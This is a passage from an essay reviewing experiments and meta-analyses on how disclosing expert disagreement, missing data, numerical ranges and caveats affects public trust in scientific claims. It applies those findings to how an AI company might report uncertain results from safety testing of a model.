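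After the missing-data message, her odds are 1 × 2 = 2 to 1, so she puts the chance that the microbe is harmless at 67 per cent. In the disagreement message, one expert says it is harmless and another of equal weight says it is harmful. The first opinion doubles the odds and the second halves them:

1 × 2 × 1/2 = 1

She is back at 50 per cent. The advice to keep drinking has less support than it had in the missing-data message, and she may trust the government less for giving it, even if she has nothing against experts who disagree.

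The same reasoning can explain why trust held up after the warnings. Suppose she thinks people should stop drinking the water if the chance of harm is above 40 per cent. This table compares the chance of harm with the government's advice:

| Message | Chance of harm | Does she agree with the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring, missing data | 33% | Yes |
| Reassuring, expert disagreement | 50% | No |
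| Warning, missing data | 67% | Yes |
| Warning, expert disagreement | 50% | Yes |

She disagrees with the government only when it reports a dispute and tells people to carry on, the combination for which Markon and Lemyre found the lowest trust. The 40 per cent threshold is arbitrary, but any threshold between 33 and 50 per cent gives the same answers.

The example doesn't explain every result. If the reader takes "current scientific studies" to be stronger evidence than preliminary data, the plain reassurance should be trusted most, but its estimated average is below that of the missing-data message. The example also doesn't show that disagreement is harmless when the evidence is balanced, and the disagreeing sources in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues lost credibility even then. The tap-water experiment can't show whether a government would also lose trust for reporting such a dispute,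 because the evidence differed between its messages.

### The precaution explanation

Markon and Lemyre's explanation also concerns how well the advice fits the evidence. They suggest that a government looks more responsible and benevolent if it recommends a precaution despite a dispute than if it denies the risk and does nothing. But people may expect data on a new hazard to be missing, and accept business as usual as long as nobody has evidence of harm.

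The best test of this idea in their data compares the two disagreement messages. Both report the same split among experts and differ only in the advice and the order of the two opinions. Trust averaged 4.64 when the government recommended a precaution and 3.63 when it did not. The effect was medium-sized (d of about 0.54) but not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.076). If the difference is real, the disagreement cannot explain it, because both groups read about the same disagreement.

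A single question about trust cannot show why people preferred the cautious government. They may have found it more benevolent, as Markon and Lemyre suggest, or more competent, because it drew a sensible conclusion from divided opinion. Another possible reason is that the reassuring government reported that some experts saw a risk, then recommended drinking the water without explaining why it had sided with the others. Markon and Lemyre acknowledge that they told readers only that experts disagreed, and they propose that agencies explain what a disagreement is about. Readers might have accepted the same advice if the government had told them, say, that the worried experts were relying on a much higher dose.

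Lalande-Markon proposed an experiment that would vary the statement about risk separately from the recommendation. A government could then say that the microbe is probably harmless but advise people to avoid tap water until scientists know more. If precaution protects trust, this message should maintain trust even when experts disagree. A fair comparison of the sources of uncertainty would also need a missing-data message in which the government says that nobody has evidence either way. In the Bayesian example, that message would leave the reader at 50 per cent, as the disagreement does.

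### From tap water to AI reports

If the company in the invented report releases its model even though its specialists are evenly divided, it is acting like the government that reassured people. Delaying the release until someone has run longer tests would be closer to what the government that warned people did. The tap-water results suggest that readers would trust the company less if it released the model, and that this decision might affect their trust more than the disagreement does.

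It is much less clear how strongly readers would react. The government in the experiment had not made KRP56 and earned nothing from it, whereas an AI company built its model and profits from releasing it. Readers could easily suspect that the company listened to the five specialists whose views suited its plans. Markon and Lemyre warn that people may not react to man-made hazards as they do to a new, natural one. Their participants also knew that the microbe was fictitious, and none had to go without tap water.

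The good result for missing data might not carry over either. Markon and Lemyre explain that result by citing experiments in which Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found that people mind missing information mainly when they can compare an uncertain option with a better-known one. Each participant in the tap-water experiment read a single message and had nothing to compare it with. Someone who reads reports from two AI companies, only one of which has run long tests, can compare them and may be less forgiving of the company that hasn't.

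Markon and Lemyre also measured trust only once, right after people read the message and before anything had contradicted the government. In an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, people read either a certain or an uncertain announcement from a government representative, and at first both groups trusted the representative equally. After they read conflicting information, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had read the certain announcement, leaving a gap of d = 0.34 between the groups. If participants in the tap-water experiment had learned a week later that experts disagreed about KRP56, the government that had mentioned no uncertainty might have lost more trust than the one that had reported the dispute from the start.

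## Comparisons across many kinds of uncertainty

The tap-water experiment was small and concerned a single invented microbe. In 2019, Gustafson and Rice ran a larger comparison with 2,247 Americans and three real topics. They divided uncertainty into four types:

| Type | Meaning | Wording in the experiment | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient | A known gap in knowledge | "much remains unknown and more research is still needed" | Missing data |
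| Technical | Error or variation, stated in numbers | "varying between 5% and 22%" | Imprecision |
| Consensus | Conflict among people or within the evidence | "some experts disagree" | Expert disagreement and contradictory data |
| Scientific | The chance that later research will overturn any finding | "future research may change this" | No equivalent |

Deficient uncertainty is an identifiable gap in knowledge, such as a test nobody has run. Scientific uncertainty applies to every finding, even well-established ones. None of the four types covers withheld information.

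The consensus type combines expert disagreement with contradictory data, and the article that participants read included both. Its subheading mentioned experts who disagreed, and its third paragraph mentioned conflicting research by other scientists. If readers trusted that article less, either could have been the cause. The tap-water experiment tested the two separately, but its groups were too small to show whether they affect trust differently.

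### Three threats to farmers

Each participant read a one-page mock news article about new research. It reported that farmers and farm workers were being harmed by climate change, by laws on labelling genetically modified (GMO) food, or by long contact with vibrating machinery such as tractors. The uncertainty appeared in the subheading, the third paragraph, a highlighted box and the conclusion. A fifth version of each article stated no uncertainty. About 150 people read each of the 15 resulting articles.

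Gustafson and Rice measured belief in the claim with six questions about how likely and how serious the harm was. They measured credibility with eight items, four on trustworthiness and four on expertise, and combined them into one score. Three more questions covered readers' intentions to help the affected workers. Readers rated the credibility of whoever made the scientific claim, so the score is weak evidence about trust in a body that publishes other people's disagreements.

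Readers noticed the differences in wording. Compared with the article that expressed no uncertainty, the deficient wording lowered ratings of how much scientists knew by about 2.0 points, and the consensus wording lowered ratings of how much scientists agreed by about 1.7 points. If readers trusted scientists less after the consensus wording, it probably wasn't because readers had missed the other caveats.

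For climate change, the scientists' credibility was 0.25 standard deviations lower (p = 0.006) and belief in the claim was 0.20 standard deviations lower when the article mentioned disagreement than when it stated no uncertainty. No other type of uncertainty significantly lowered credibility or belief. The effects were small, with differences between the five versions of the article accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation in credibility and 2 per cent in belief.

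For machinery, consensus uncertainty produced significantly lower credibility than each of the other three types, but not than the article without uncertainty. The average credibility scores, in standard deviations from the overall mean, were 0.19 for deficient uncertainty, 0.12 for technical, 0.01 for scientific and −0.22 for consensus. (The published text gives the last figure as 0.22, evidently without its minus sign.) Standardised scores average zero across equal groups, so the remaining group must have scored about

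0 − (0.19 + 0.12 + 0.01 − 0.22) = −0.10

On this estimate, mentioning disagreement lowered credibility by 0.12 and admitting gaps raised it by 0.29. The tap-water results were similar, with trust highest after admitting missing data and lowest after mentioning disagreement. But Gustafson and Rice report no significant gain from admitting gaps, so this pattern is only tentative.

For GMO labelling, the type of uncertainty made no significant overall difference, and the article that stated no uncertainty had the lowest belief and credibility scores. Gustafson and Rice suggest that participants already thought scientists disagreed about GMOs, so they found an article that expressed no doubt less believable. The American insurers also seemed to forgive disagreement more easily where they expected it. People who already know that specialists argue about the dangers of AI might react the same way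 to an AI report.

Compared with stating no uncertainty, only consensus uncertainty did harm in this experiment, and only for climate change. This is how the experiment is usually summarized, but it doesn't show that the topic matters. The loss of credibility was 0.25 for climate and roughly 0.12 for machinery, and groups of 150 are too small to distinguish those two figures. The climate result for credibility is also fairly weak. Its overall test corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, and Gustafson and Rice ran nine such tests, one for each combination of topic and outcome. If nothing had any effect, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one of nine independent tests reached that level.

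As in the tap-water experiment, the disagreement also gave readers evidence against the claim, which the other three types did not.

### Counting losses in 48 publications

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted earlier experiments into the same four types. They found 48 publications, with 68 experiments and 38,947 participants, that compared a message stating uncertainty with one that did not. They concluded that consensus uncertainty never had a positive effect on readers as a whole and accounted for most of the negative effects. Technical uncertainty had positive effects or none. Deficient uncertainty had positive effects in six publications and negative effects in seven.

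The review lists 17 publications in which consensus uncertainty had a negative effect. In seven of them, the only negative effect was that readers thought scientists were less certain or became less certain themselves. People who read that scientists disagree ought to conclude that the matter is less settled, so this effect shows that they understood the message. They may trust the scientists as much as before.

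Credibility gives a weaker pattern. Twelve of the publications measured it after consensus uncertainty, and the review records a loss in four:

- The tap-water experiment.
- Gustafson and Rice's own 2019 experiment.
- An experiment by Chang (2015), in which 120 students read contradictory health news.
- Two experiments by Broomell and Kane (2017) on psychological research, with 598 people in total.

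The tap-water experiment shouldn't count as evidence of a loss of credibility, because stating disagreement did not significantly lower trust compared with stating no uncertainty. That leaves three of the twelve publications. The other eight found no general loss of credibility.

The claim that consensus uncertainty never helps also depends on what counts as help. In one experiment on electromagnetic fields, consensus uncertainty improved readers' opinion of the state of scientific knowledge. This should count as a positive effect if a fall in perceived certainty counts as a negative one. Gustafson and Rice also excluded experiments that spread the conflict over several messages. In one of these, Jensen and Hurley (2012) found that conflicting stories about toxic sewage sludge lowered scientists' credibility, but conflicting stories about returning grey wolves to populated areas raised it.

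The finding that technical uncertainty does not harm trust also has exceptions. Johnson and Slovic (1995) found that expressing this uncertainty made readers trust the source more but rate its expertise lower. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reported later experiments in which numerical ranges slightly lowered trust in the numbers (d = −0.15).

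Counting significant results would be a poor way to combine experiments even if the coding were perfect. If disagreement always lowered credibility by 0.2 standard deviations and every experiment had 100 readers per version, only about 29 per cent of the experiments would produce a significant result. A reviewer with twelve such experiments would count three or four losses and might decide that disagreement is usually harmless, even though it did the same harm in all twelve. We therefore can't tell from the count in the review whether disagreement causes a small loss everywhere or a larger loss in a few cases.

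### Averaging the effects

A *meta-analysis* avoids this problem by averaging the effects themselves, giving more weight to the more precise studies. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 71 studies from 43 articles, with 62,895 participants. It merged deficient and scientific uncertainty into one type, "epistemic", so its closest category to missing data also includes general reminders that science changes. The table gives the average effects as Cohen's d, with 95% intervals. Negative figures mean that ratings were lower after a message with uncertainty than after one without it.

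| Type | Credibility | Attitudes and beliefs | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.17) | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.10) | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.05) |
| Consensus | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.00) | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.00) |
| Technical | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.02) | −0.15 (−0.24 to −0.07) | 0.04 (−0.19 to 0.28) |

The later results support only part of the 2020 pattern. Technical and consensus uncertainty had almost the same effect on credibility, and neither effect was significant, so technical uncertainty no longer looks safer. Technical uncertainty also had a significant negative effect on attitudes and beliefs, though that average comes from just three studies. Consensus uncertainty affected attitudes and beliefs slightly more than credibility, as one would expect if readers treat disagreement as evidence against a claim.

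The comparison closest to this subject is between epistemic and consensus uncertainty. Their effects on credibility differ by

0.09 − (−0.08) = 0.17

If the two sets of studies were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about 0.03 to 0.31. So missing data probably reduce an issuer's credibility less than conflict does, but the difference is much smaller than in the tap-water experiment (d = 0.74 after reassuring messages). The difference also comes mostly from comparing separate experiments, which varied in topic and readers as well as in type of uncertainty.

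Guo and colleagues excluded 23 articles because they could not get the necessary statistics. Researchers may be more likely to omit statistics for non-significant results, which would make the averages somewhat too large. The effect also varied by subject. With all types of uncertainty combined, credibility fell slightly for health topics (d = −0.08) but did not change significantly for technology (d = 0.05). Technology is the closer match to AI, although the category consisted of topics such as nanotechnology and gene editing.

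A second meta-analysis, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), examined only trust in the source. It combined 28 studies and found no overall effect; 23 of the 28 had null results. But an overall average can hide differences between types of uncertainty. If missing data raised trust by 0.09 and disagreement lowered it by 0.08, an even mixture of the two would average almost zero.

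Faulty comparisons could also make an effect look smaller than it is. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), a magazine's summary of the work, 18 of the 28 experiments used words such as "about" or "maybe" in the version that was supposed to have no uncertainty. Dries and colleagues still found no effect in the seven studies without major flaws of this kind. They also point out that most of the studies used fictitious settings without real communicators. Readers of an AI company's report usually know the company already, and their opinion of it could affect how they react to an admission of uncertainty.

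Readers who distrust experts can react to uncertainty in the opposite way from readers who trust them. In experiments described in Gustafson and Rice's review, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) varied the share of experts who agreed about environmental policy, with figures such as 60, 80 and 98 per cent. Greater agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who did not, perhaps because near-unanimity looked like collusion. Someone who distrusts an AI company might similarly be more suspicious of ten advisers who all agree than of ten who are divided.

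*Navigating doubt* (2026) compared sources of uncertainty directly in an experiment. People read about a new medicine, and three versions of the text gave different sources for the uncertainty about it. Stating uncertainty made people think the medicine was less effective and made them less willing to take it. The source of the uncertainty did not change these effects or the credibility of the message. This result is closer to the small differences in the meta-analyses than to the large one in the tap-water experiment.

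### Who is to blame for the gap

Older research on food suggests that the four types may leave out something readers care about. Miles and Frewer (2003), in *Public perception of scientific uncertainty in relation to food hazards*, asked people how serious five hazards were for themselves and others, given different types of uncertainty. The hazards were BSE ("mad cow disease"), high-fat diets, salmonella, pesticides and genetic modification. The type of uncertainty did not change how serious people thought the risks were.

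This doesn't contradict the findings on credibility, because a person can think two risks equally serious and still blame the issuer for only one of them. The type of hazard did make a difference. When a message stated uncertainty, people rated pesticides and genetic modification as more serious than the other three hazards. Miles and Frewer argued that people feel they have little control over these two and expect institutions to protect them, so if those institutions admit uncertainty, the hazard seems out of control. Most people have as little control over how a company tests an AI model, so they might be alarmed for the same reason if the company admits uncertainty, whatever source of uncertainty it gives.

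People do distinguish between reasons for not knowing when researchers ask about blame. *Public preferences for informed choice under conditions of risk uncertainty* (Frewer, Miles and colleagues, 2002), a survey about food risks, found that respondents accepted uncertainty from the scientific process more readily than uncertainty caused by the government's inaction or lack of interest. Respondents also wanted to hear about uncertainty as soon as anyone identified it. The researchers advised agencies to focus on explaining their efforts to reduce it.

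Both kinds of gap can count as deficient uncertainty, and an issuer could write "much remains unknown" about either. Gustafson and Rice's article on farmers said only that scientists had done very little research, not whether anyone should have done more. If readers supply their own reason for the gap, some will excuse the issuer and others will blame it, which could be why experiments on missing data give such mixed results.

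## Admitting missing data and imprecise numbers

An issuer might lose some trust just by admitting that nobody knows the answer. That loss is the baseline for judging any loss from reporting a dispute or concealing results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* contains five experiments on this baseline, with 5,780 participants in all.

### Ranges and caveats

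In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text with a figure from an official report. One text gave the number of unemployed people in the UK as 1,484,000. Some readers saw only the figure, others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and the rest saw the figure with a caveat that there was some uncertainty and it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The caveat lowered trust in the number much more than the range did. Average trust in the number was 4.52 when the text included no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the caveat. The small drop with the range could be due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order. Results were similar for texts about tigers in India and global temperature.

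In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (2021), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 participants in 12 countries in the spring of 2020. All participants read that about 17 per cent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also read a range of 10 to 34 per cent, and others read a caveat like the earlier one. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, compared with a text with neither a range nor a caveat. The first two rows combine the four online experiments in the earlier work.

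| Experiments | Stated uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in those who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four online experiments | Range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Four online experiments | Caveat | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Twelve countries | Range | −0.10 | −0.04 (from the averages) |
| Twelve countries | Caveat | −0.18 | −0.09 |

Neither effect of a range on trust in the producers was significant. The range for hospital care reached twice the central figure, yet trust in the number fell by only 0.14 points on a seven-point scale. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these data in a peer-reviewed article with almost the same title and drew the same conclusions. In their second experiment, with 2,309 people in the UK, a range did little harm whether the figure was an estimate of current COVID-19 deaths or a forecast of future ones.

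The caveat reduced trust less in the 12 countries than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because people already considered figures about a new disease uncertain. It raised the perceived uncertainty of the number by 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 in the earlier experiments.

### Why a caveat costs more

A caveat may convey more doubt than a numerical range. The range for unemployment extended less than 5 per cent either side of the estimate, but a reader told only that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" might imagine a much bigger error. Participants rated the number as more uncertain after the caveat (5.82) than after the range (4.78). The two messages therefore conveyed different amounts of uncertainty, and some of the lost trust in the number may be a sensible reaction to the vaguer one.

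The second experiment varied the amount of uncertainty by halving or doubling the range and by changing the caveat to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. Trust in the producers was 4.34 with the least uncertainty, 4.01 with the middle amount and 4.23 with the most. If readers had been responding to the amount, trust should have been lowest with the most uncertainty. They probably did not know what a normal margin of error for unemployment was.

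Small changes in wording mattered about as much. In the third experiment, an article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly lower trust in the number, but adding "±99,000", which describes the same interval, did. With about 150 readers per version, this difference may be due to chance. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, but it didn't make readers see the number as less certain either, so an issuer that relies on this word conveys little uncertainty.

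The caveat affected trust in the producers less than trust in the number. It significantly lowered trust in the producers only in the first of the four online experiments. In the fourth, which used a national sample and the more controversial subject of migration, the caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.42 standard deviations but did not significantly change trust in the civil servants responsible for it.

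The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Depending on the version they saw, visitors to a real article read that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range included the previous rate, so a careful reader could have doubted whether unemployment had risen. Among the 1,531 people who answered the questions, those shown the range found the figure slightly less certain (d = 0.19), but trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not differ significantly between versions. The BBC did not publish a version with the full caveat, the wording that had reduced trust in the earlier online experiments.

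If these results carry over, an AI company can give a model's success rate as "between 10 and 30 per cent" without losing much trust. But BBC readers rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7, and an AI company may be trusted less to begin with. Its readers may also worry more about whether the tests were any good than about the width of the interval.

### Admitting that the evidence is weak

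Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, studied doubt about the evidence behind a number. Across three experiments in 2020, 6,489 people in the UK read an estimate of how many of every 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. In the first experiment, the estimate was 8. Some participants also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain "because there is disagreement between experts", and others that it was uncertain "because there is a lack of data".

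This comparison is close to fair, unlike the one in the tap-water experiment, because the two statements differ only in the reason they give and neither suggests that the true figure is higher or lower.

Both statements reduced trust in the information, by 0.24 standard deviations for disagreement and 0.28 for missing data. The difference was 0.05 and not significant. With about 650 readers per version, the 95% interval for that difference runs from disagreement reducing trust by about 0.06 more to missing data reducing it by about 0.16 more. The third experiment, with about 300 readers per version, found no difference at all.

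This result seriously challenges the idea that readers punish disagreement more than ignorance, but only where belief in the claim is concerned. Participants rated how accurate, reliable and trustworthy the death rate was, and the text didn't say who had issued it. They might have trusted the figure equally in both cases and still thought less of experts who couldn't agree. "Disagreement between experts" is also a very brief description of a dispute. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people might pay more attention to the reason for the uncertainty if the information affected them more directly or if they saw the experts' conflicting estimates.

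Explaining why the evidence was low in quality didn't seem to help either. In the third experiment, compared with a version that didn't mention quality, trust was 0.31 standard deviations lower when the text called the evidence "low" in quality without explanation, and 0.23 lower when it gave either disagreement or missing data as the reason. Only the first difference was significant, but the three labels did not differ significantly from each other.

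Trust also fell when readers learned that nobody could grade the evidence. In the second experiment, the statement that its quality "could be high or could be low" reduced trust by 0.36 standard deviations. In the third, that statement had about the same effect as calling the evidence low quality. Calling the evidence "high" quality raised trust only a little, and the increase was usually not statistically significant.

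One explanation is that people assume a published figure rests on good evidence until told otherwise. If so, an issuer that keeps quiet about weak evidence is trusted as if its evidence were strong. The loss of trust after an admission is then at least partly a correction, and an issuer shouldn't count all of it as harm done by candour.

For an AI company, short tests and small numbers of testers are weaknesses of this kind. If the British results also apply to AI companies, admitting these weaknesses would lower trust in the company's conclusions by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Trust in the company itself could rise or fall.

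A company may also have to admit both kinds of doubt at once. Howe and colleagues (2019) found that giving a range with a climate forecast raised trust, but the gain disappeared when the message also included an admission that some of the uncertainty had no known bounds. An AI company would be in a similar position if it gave a range for the attacks it had tested and then said that it couldn't estimate what a more skilled attacker would achieve. Their result suggests that the second admission would cancel the trust gained by giving the range, but would not leave the company less trusted than if it had mentioned neither.

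### Who rewards candour

An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions among readers. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, looked for such reactions in two experiments with Americans. In the first, they asked 601 people how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were, then showed them a statement from an unnamed scientific institute that the vaccines were or were not linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face. Half of the statements also admitted uncertainty and explained that data were missing. In the second, they asked 1,001 people about extreme weather, then told them that hurricanes had or had not become more frequent since 1900.

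Without an admission of uncertainty, people trusted the institute much more when its evidence fitted what they already believed. The admission weakened that tendency in the vaccine experiment and almost eliminated it in the hurricane experiment. For hurricanes, the statistical model gives the effect of the admission on trust in the institute as

effect = 0.12 − 0.41 × fit

"Fit" is how well the evidence matches the reader's prior belief. Fit and changes in trust are both measured in standard deviations. The admission lowers trust by 0.29 for a reader whose fit is one standard deviation above average and raises it by 0.53 for a reader whose fit is one below. For vaccines, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.18 and a gain of 0.34.

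The vaccine results are weaker than those figures suggest. The loss of trust in the institute was significant only for readers near the top of the six-point scale of fit. In separate analyses of the two kinds of evidence, the pattern appeared for the statement that reported no link but not for the one that reported a link. The hurricane experiment, which was larger, found the pattern for both kinds.

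Doubters may have responded well to the admission of uncertainty because it brought the claim closer to their own view, rather than because they valued honesty. Adding "but this is uncertain" to a statement that hurricanes have become more frequent weakens the claim, moving it closer to what doubters already think and further from what believers think. In the hurricane experiment, participants' ratings of how well the evidence fitted their beliefs changed in this way.

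The experiment on migration figures found nothing similar. People who viewed immigration favourably trusted the figures and the civil servants more, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty as everyone else did. Dries and colleagues suggest those messages were not controversial enough. A net migration figure doesn't directly contradict anyone's opinion of immigration, whereas "no link with Bell's palsy" contradicts the belief that vaccines are unsafe.

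Among people who already thought the vaccines safe, those who read that the finding of no link was uncertain were more likely to believe in a link than those who read only the finding. These readers therefore took the admission of uncertainty into account even though it made them trust the information less.

On this evidence, admitting gaps in the testing would make a reassuring report about an AI model more trusted by people who fear the model and less trusted by people who already think it's safe. But critics might be less generous to a company they know than these participants were to an unnamed institute. The researchers left the institute unnamed because existing opinions of a real institute could have hidden the effect. They also recruited unusually many people at both extremes of belief, which makes opposite reactions easier to detect but means the averages don't describe the American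 public.

### When the first finding turns out wrong

Almost all of the 28 experiments in the 2026 meta-analysis of trust in the source measured trust immediately after reading, according to Reporterzy.info. Admitting missing data or imprecise numbers could lower trust at publication but prevent a larger loss later if new evidence overturns the finding.

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, tested both stages with 2,165 people in the UK in December 2020, as COVID-19 vaccination was beginning. Some participants read that a hypothetical vaccine was 90 per cent effective, and others that 2 in 10,000 people would develop serious side effects. A third of each group saw only that figure. Another third also saw a range (83 to 97 per cent for effectiveness, or 1 to 6 in 10,000 for side effects). The rest saw the range and an explanation of why the estimate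 could not be exact.

At this stage, the ranges did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. The only significant negative effect was that people who read the explained range for side effects rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale. The explanation mentioned that side effects might appear after the trial, so these readers had learned of a possible danger as well as a reason for the uncertainty.

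Participants then read that new data from the manufacturer showed the vaccine was only 83 per cent effective, or that it caused serious side effects in 6 out of 10,000 people. Each figure was the worst value in the range given earlier. Of those who had seen only "90 per cent", 11 per cent said the new figure was about what they had expected, compared with 30 per cent of those who had seen the range and 32 per cent of those who had also read the explanation. For side effects, the shares were 36, 46 and 48 per cent.

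After the bad news, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were significantly more willing to have the vaccine than people who had not. The result for side effects was in the same direction but fell just short of significance. However, the bad news lowered willingness by an average of only 0.14 points, so there was little loss for a range to prevent.

The ranges protected people's willingness to take the vaccine but made little difference to how safe or effective they thought it was. The similar beliefs make sense, because everyone had now read the same updated figure. Those who had seen only the first estimate may have been less willing because they felt misled. Stedtnitz and colleagues could not test this because they did not measure whether trust in the manufacturer changed.

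In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues measured trust in a fictitious health authority. In their online experiment with 800 people, the authority announced that a new COVID-19 vaccine did not cause inflammation of the heart muscle. One version of the announcement expressed no uncertainty, and another expressed uncertainty without explaining it. According to Undark, a third attributed the uncertainty to the small number of people vaccinated so far, and a fourth to the difficulty of tracking patients. Participants then learned that the announcement had been wrong. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty, and explaining the uncertainty did not appear to harm trust.

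The experiment in which a government representative announced a COVID-19 vaccine put this protection at 0.34 standard deviations. We can compare that benefit with the initial costs. Suppose an admission costs an issuer *c* in trust if its finding holds up and gains it *b* if new evidence overturns the finding, which happens with probability *p*. The admission raises expected trust if

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c)

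If the benefit *b* is 0.34 and a caveat lowers trust by 0.21, as in the four online experiments, admitting uncertainty raises trust on average when the chance of being overturned is above 38 per cent. The threshold is 21 per cent with the loss of 0.09 from the 12 countries, and 8 per cent with the loss of 0.03 for a range. These figures are rough because the losses and the benefit come from different experiments. The experiment that found the benefit found no initial loss, in which case admitting uncertainty raises trust on average whenever there is some chance of being wrong.

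Findings about AI models may be overturned quite often, since a later test can reveal an ability that earlier ones missed. But in Stedtnitz and colleagues' vaccine experiment, the correction arrived within a single survey, while a company might publish one months later, when few readers remember its caveats. Neither that experiment nor *When evidence changes* attributed the original uncertainty to disagreement among experts, so mentioning a dispute early may not protect trust in the same way.

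The new vaccine data also stayed within the published range. If the vaccine had turned out to be 70 per cent effective, the manufacturer would have had to explain why both its estimate and its range were wrong. An AI company runs the same risk if its interval reflects only the number of test runs and not the chance that its testers failed to elicit the model's best performance.

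## Who voices the doubt, and why experts seem to disagree

The company in the invented report could admit that its tests lasted only four hours each, or it could keep quiet and an outside laboratory could point this out. Readers learn about the same missing data either way, but in the second case they may also wonder whether the company overlooked the problem or hid it. If the company still stands by its conclusion, readers also see a dispute between experts.

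### The same caveat from insiders and outsiders

Researchers have studied this difference mainly with news about medical research. In *Simplifying Science* (2007), Jensen gave 910 college students one of five articles about cancer research. The articles expressed no uncertainty, a little or a lot, and the doubts came either from the scientists who did the research or from unconnected scientists. Students trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the scientists responsible for the research expressed more uncertainty. Gretton and Mastroianni, discussing Jensen's 2008 article on this subject, add that ratings of expertise did not change. Scientists gain nothing obvious by criticising their own study, so readers may take the criticism as a sign of honesty.

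Later experiments with cancer news gave different results:

- Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues (2011), in *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, used four stories and 1,082 participants. Stories with caveats made people less fatalistic about cancer (p = 0.039). But it was the stories mentioning a second, unaffiliated researcher that went with greater trust in the medical professions (p = 0.001).
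- Ratcliff, Jensen and colleagues (2018) repeated the student experiment with people recruited in shopping malls, who read four articles. As Gretton and Mastroianni report, caveats from the study's own scientist raised the credibility of the journalists but not of the scientists, compared with an article containing little uncertainty.
- Jensen, Pokharel and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Uncertain Science to the Public*, again varied the amount of uncertainty and who expressed it, this time with 880 adults. They studied fatalism, backlash against health advice and information overload, so their experiment says little about trust in scientists.

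The first two results conflict less than they seem to, because students in the original experiment rated the scientists in the story, whereas the 2011 participants rated medical professions in general. An outsider who checks a study may make the whole profession look well run, even if the check embarrasses the person who did the study. Similarly, outside evaluators could raise trust in AI testing generally and lower trust in the company whose tests they criticise, though nobody in these experiments rated both a profession and the individuals in it.

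The mall experiment is harder to reconcile with the student one, because both measured the scientists' credibility. Gretton and Mastroianni suggest that people with more formal education may accept caveats more readily, which would explain why the scientists gained credibility with students but not with shoppers. The gain among students may also have been partly due to chance. Scientists did not lose credibility by criticising their own work in either experiment.

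Ratcliff and Wicke (2022), in *How the public evaluates media representations of uncertain science*, gave members of the American public an article on the genetics of the brain. Torres Vera, in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, a summary for general readers, explains that they adapted a *Newsweek* article about newly discovered genetic markers for depression. Each participant read one of four versions, assigned at random, which presented the discovery as either certain or uncertain and attributed the comments on it to either the scientists who had made it or others. One doubt was whether the markers would ever improve prevention or treatment.

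Overall, uncertainty did not change how credible participants found the article, how trustworthy they found the scientists, or how objectively the scientists seemed to describe the research. But participants found the article more credible and the scientists more objective when the scientists behind the discovery, rather than outsiders, expressed the doubts. Torres Vera writes that participants trusted the study less when outsiders expressed doubts, but Ratcliff and Wicke's abstract supports a narrower conclusion. It reports a difference in credibility and objectivity, but no drop in the scientists' trustworthiness after outside criticism.

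The reaction also depended on the reader. People who said they liked to be told about uncertainty trusted the scientists more when the research was uncertain, especially when the scientists said so themselves. People who choose to read a long safety report on an AI model may well share this preference. If so, the company would gain more trust by admitting that its tests were short than the average reader's reaction suggests.

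Experts can still lose trust by criticising their own work. In a long COVID experiment that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, a scientist estimated how common the condition was and then called the result "of limited significance". People trusted that scientist less than one who expressed no doubt, although ratings of competence, integrity and benevolence did not change. Gretton and Mastroianni suspect that the doubt was too strong. Readers might reasonably wonder why a scientist would publish an estimate and then say that it means little.

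Readers may also give a source less credit for candour if it has something to sell. Longman and colleagues (2012) had people read about the side effects of an acne medicine. Stating the risk as a range rather than a single figure made the source seem less credible, except when a local doctor gave a fairly narrow range. A pharmaceutical company lost credibility even with a range that narrow. An AI company reporting on its own model is in a similar position to the pharmaceutical company.

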